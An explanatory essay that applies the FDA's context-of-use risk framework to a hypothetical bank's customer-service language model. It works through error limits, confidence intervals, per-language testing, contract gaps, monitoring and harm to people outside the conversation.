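A model is fit for purpose if it is good enough for one stated use, under stated conditions, judged against limits set beforehand. Nobody can decide this from the model alone or from its ranking. A model that gets one answer in fifty wrong could be excellent at suggesting names for a savings account but unacceptable at telling customers how long they have to report a stolen card. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026), a paper on a clinical language model, points out that rankings compare models overall without showing whether a particular user will accept a particular answer.

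### Context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest official method for judging a model by its use. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The central idea is the context of use, meaning a model's specific role and scope in answering a specific question. A company has to describe what it will do with the model's output and what other evidence it will consider.

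The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model alone to decide which participants are low-risk and can go home. Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks images of every vial to see whether the volume is wrong. The manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch.

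The FDA assesses a model's risk by combining two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be, including how likely the harm is. Drug A's model is high-risk because both factors are high. Drug B's is medium-risk because a wrong volume could cause medication errors, but the batch measurements keep the model's influence low. A company can therefore reduce the risk by adding an independent check, without changing the model.

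The guidance is not binding and still seems to be a draft as of early December 2026. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as a draft, and Henderson, in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, notes that the comment period closed in April 2025. FDA (2026) has since asked for comments on medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports assessing those devices by how independently they act and how much a wrong output would matter (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

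The FDA's seven steps also work for uses the agency did not write them for, such as banking. The table applies them to a hypothetical bank that wants a foundation model to answer customers' questions online.

| FDA step | The invented bank's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | What should the bank tell a customer who asks about fees, cards, payments or branches? |
| 2. Define the context of use | The assistant handles 140,000 English and 60,000 Spanish conversations a month, using the bank's help pages. It can't see accounts or move money. Nobody checks its answers before customers read them. |
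| 3. Assess the risk | Influence is high, because most customers will rely on the answer alone. Consequence is medium, because a wrong answer can cost money but the bank can usually put it right. |
| 4. Plan the assessment | Test each language separately on past customers' questions, with a limit of 2% |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Staff who speak the language grade each conversation |
| 6. Record the results and any departures from the plan | The bank planned 2,000 conversations in each language but had enough Spanish-speaking graders for only 600 |
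| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | English passes and Spanish fails |

### Testing against the limit

Before testing, the bank decided that at most 2% of conversations could contain a materially wrong answer, which it defined as one that could make somebody lose money, miss a deadline or lose a legal right. A language passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 2%, and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the bank needs more tests. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining limits with confidence intervals to support decisions about releasing AI products.

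| Source | Errors | Rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's card, English | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.3% to 3.1% | Unsettled |
| Developer's card, Spanish | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown | Unsettled |
| Bank's test, English | 22 of 2,000 | 1.1% | 0.7% to 1.7% | Pass |
| Bank's test, Spanish | 27 of 600 | 4.5% | 3.1% to 6.5% | Fail |

(These intervals use Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for low rates than the simpler one.)

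The true error rate could easily be 3%, even though the developer's figure of 2.0% just meets the limit. The bank's own test is larger and the model made fewer mistakes on it, so it shows that the model meets the limit in English.

At these rates, the bank should expect about 1,540 English conversations with a material error each month (140,000 × 1.1%) and 2,700 Spanish ones (60,000 × 4.5%). Spanish conversations would make up 30% of the total but 64% of those with a material error.

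An average across the two tests would have hidden this. They found 49 errors in 2,600 conversations, or 1.9%, which is within the limit. Adjusted to the real mix of languages, the rate is 2.1%, which is over the limit, because 30% of real conversations are in Spanish, compared with only 23% of the test conversations. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) recommends comparing the test data with the data expected in use, which would have exposed the problem.

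The bank should also read the errors. Suppose 21 of the 22 errors in English concern fees and ordinary deadlines, but in the remaining one, the assistant tells a fraud victim to wait until Monday before calling. One case in 2,000 would mean about 70 a month, and some of those customers could lose their savings. The 2% limit is too high for a mistake like this, so the bank adds a rule that sends anyone who mentions fraud or a lost card straight to a person.

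### What to do about Spanish

When the evidence isn't good enough for the risk, the FDA says a company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously, add training data, add controls, change the modelling approach, or revise or reject the context of use.

The whole Spanish interval is already above 2%, so more testing alone won't help the bank. To reduce the model's influence, the bank could have staff check each Spanish answer before it is sent. If they caught 60% of the errors, the rate would fall from 4.5% to 1.8%. But another test of 600 conversations would then show about 11 errors, with an interval of roughly 1.0% to 3.3%. Because that interval still includes 2%, the bank would need a larger test. The test should include the staff, since the FDA recommends measuring the performance of the person and the model together when a person is involved.

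The cause of the errors may suggest a better remedy. Suppose 19 of the 27 errors happened because the relevant help page existed only in English and the model mistranslated banking terms. The bank could translate those pages and test again with new conversations. Staff would handle Spanish conversations until the assistant passes.

### Weighing the gaps in the card

The developer tested for toxicity in English, without the bank's system prompt. The bank's graders found no abusive answers in their 2,000 English conversations, so by the rule of three the rate is probably below 0.15%. There could still be up to 210 abusive conversations a month, so the bank adds a filter.

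The card also reports a high score for political even-handedness. This hardly matters to the bank, which doesn't want the assistant to discuss politics at all. A model with a worse score would suit the bank just as well if it reliably steered customers back to banking. When the bank tests the assistant, it declines 288 of 300 political questions (96%), but it also wrongly declines 10 of 200 banking questions that sound political, such as whether a new law caps overdraft fees. The bank rewrites the assistant's instructions and repeats both tests.

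The developer forbids using the model to decide who gets credit, so the assistant has to refer customers to staff if they ask whether they qualify for a loan. If the bank had wanted the assistant to approve loans, the bank should have stopped considering this model when it read the policy.

The training record leaves out the share of Spanish, the names of upstream models and what happens to customers' conversations. The table shows how the bank could deal with these and other gaps.

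| Gap | Response | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| No Spanish results or share of Spanish in the training data | Local test | Errors stay above the limit after changes (stop Spanish only) |
| No named upstream models | Local test of refusals on 500 ordinary questions, including ones about debt, fraud and bereavement | The assistant often refuses to help and new instructions don't fix it |
| Training data ends in March 2026 | Safeguard: the assistant receives current fees and rules with each question; local test on those that have changed | It keeps giving old fees |
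| No information on whether the developer keeps conversations | Contract: no training on them, deletion after 30 days | The developer refuses these terms |
| No promise to keep the same version | Contract: a fixed version for a year and 90 days' notice of retirement | The developer can replace the model without warning |
| No results for customers who try to trick the assistant | Local test; safeguard: no access to accounts or payments | Tricks expose other customers' information |

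A contract might only compensate the bank after a failure, which doesn't help a customer who missed a mortgage payment because of a wrong answer. If a failure would cause serious harm that the bank could neither prevent nor undo, the project should stop even if the developer offers to pay for the damage.

Some gaps don't matter for the bank's use. For example, the card omits how much source code was in the training data.

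### The written decision

The bank records its decision in a form that staff can use without having attended the meeting:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approved in English for 12 months; rejected in Spanish |
| Approved use | General questions about fees, cards, payments and branches, on the bank's website and app |
| Excluded | Questions about a customer's own account, financial advice, credit decisions, politics |
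| Evidence | The saved card, both local tests, the exact model version and the system prompt |
| Conditions | The contract terms above are in force. The assistant handles 10% of English conversations in the first month. Fraud and lost cards go straight to a person. Customers can ask for a person at any time. The bank uses the staff time it saves to shorten the Spanish queue. |
| Owner | The head of customer service, by name, who can switch the assistant off. The risk team must agree before it restarts. |
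| Monitoring | Staff grade 1,000 random conversations a month and investigate if 18 or more contain a material error |
| Events that reopen the decision | A new model version or system prompt; access to accounts; more than 180,000 English conversations a month; a serious harm; a failed monthly check; a request to add Spanish |

At the tested error rate, staff would find 18 or more errors by chance in about 3% of months. If the true rate rose to 2%, they would find that many in about 70% of months.

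The first month matters because customers may write differently to an assistant than they did to staff. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "decision-ready evidence" for indicators from observing AI in use that help people outside the technical team decide whether to buy or deploy it. If the assistant handled 10% of English conversations, the bank would have 14,000 to sample from and would expect about 154 material errors, compared with 1,540 at full volume. If the assistant did much worse than in the test, far fewer customers would suffer than at full volume.

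### The same model as a drafting tool

Suppose the bank also wants the model to draft internal documents, such as minutes and procedure summaries, in both languages. Staff will correct each draft before circulating it, so the model has less influence, and a mistake they miss is less likely to harm a customer.

The bank could set a looser limit in advance, allowing material errors in up to 10% of drafts before correction. If 9 of 200 Spanish drafts contain a material error, the rate is 4.5%, with an interval of about 2.4% to 8.3%. The tool would pass, although the same Spanish error rate ruled out the customer assistant. The bank would name a different owner and approve both languages. It wouldn't need a rule about fraud victims, and checking a sample every quarter would probably be enough monitoring.

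The contract's data terms might have to be stricter, though, because staff could paste confidential documents into the tool. A drafting tool also isn't necessarily low-risk. The FDA leaves drafting and internal workflows out of its guidance only if they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. At the bank, the original assessment no longer applies if staff start sending the tool's drafts to customers or follow an incorrect summary of the fraud procedure.

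### Who sets the limit

With 200,000 conversations a month, a limit of 2% allows 4,000 with a material error. The people who approve the limit should see both numbers, because 2% alone sounds strict. They can use statistics to check whether the assistant meets the limit, but they have to decide for themselves how much harm to accept in return for faster answers.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues that deciding how accurate a model must be involves values as well as technical judgement. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, which leaves organisations to decide what is appropriate for their own use. According to the paper, this flexibility is useful but could lead to harmful choices.

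The model's developer can't set the limit because it doesn't know how the bank will use the model. The team that wants to launch the assistant does know, but has a reason to be lenient. It would be better for that team to propose a limit, for the risk and complaints teams to challenge it, and for a senior manager to sign it before testing. The bank could also ask customers which mistakes they would mind most. They might be stricter than the bank about wrong deadlines and more relaxed about wrong branch opening hours.

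*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* also asks whether a system has to meet the threshold for every relevant group. The bank requires this for each language, but English speakers also include different groups. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 English test conversations came from people who speak English as a second language, and 6 of those conversations (3%) had a material error. The interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, so the bank can't tell whether this group passes. It could test more of these conversations before launch, or launch with extra monitoring for the group. It can't test every group this way, because each needs hundreds of tests, and with enough groups some will appear to fail by chance. So the bank should choose the groups in advance, starting with those most likely to get wrong answers or be harmed by them.

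### Comparing the model with people

The decision to send Spanish conversations to staff assumes that staff do better. Suppose the same graders check 600 past conversations between Spanish-speaking customers and staff, and find material errors in 30 (5%). Staff would then make material errors in about 3,000 of 60,000 conversations, compared with 2,700 for the assistant that failed.

This is a serious objection to a fixed limit, because rejecting the assistant might leave Spanish speakers with slightly worse answers and a longer wait. But the difference between 27 and 30 errors in 600 could easily be chance, and equal error rates don't mean equal harm. An employee may notice that a customer is confused and correct the mistake, while the assistant may give the same wrong answer about a fee to thousands of people. On the other hand, the bank can correct the assistant's answer for everyone at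 once, whereas it would have to retrain many employees to fix the same mistake.

Before it sets the limit, the bank should have the same graders measure staff errors, without telling them who wrote each answer. If staff really get 5% wrong, a 2% limit for the assistant doesn't protect Spanish speakers unless the bank also improves its human service. The bank could reasonably require the assistant to do clearly better than staff, and apply that rule to a new test. If it relaxed the limit only after seeing the first result, staff would learn that they could negotiate any limit.

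Later comparisons also need care. Once the assistant handles the easy questions, staff will get a larger share of the difficult ones. Their error rate may then rise even though they are working as well as before, which would make the assistant look better by comparison.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

Some wrong answers benefit the customer and hurt somebody else. Suppose the assistant tells customers that they can dispute a card payment whenever they regret a purchase. Some of them get their money back, and small shops lose the sale and perhaps the goods. The customers have no reason to complain, and a grader who thinks only about them might not count the answer as materially wrong. This is why the bank's definition refers to a cost to "somebody".

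Other outsiders could include a person whose former partner asks the assistant how to get into a joint account, or the victims of a fraudster who asks it which transfers the bank is least likely to stop. They take no part in deciding to use the assistant and get none of the benefit. If the bank sets its limits by comparing only its own savings and losses, it will accept too many of these mistakes.

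The bank can include such cases in its tests, with a much lower limit for answers that could help someone commit fraud. It can ask shopkeepers and groups that support fraud victims what could go wrong, and let people who aren't customers report problems. It should also monitor figures that reflect harm to outsiders. If shops successfully contest twice as many disputed payments after the launch, the bank should check what the assistant has been telling customers, even if its monthly sample looks normal.
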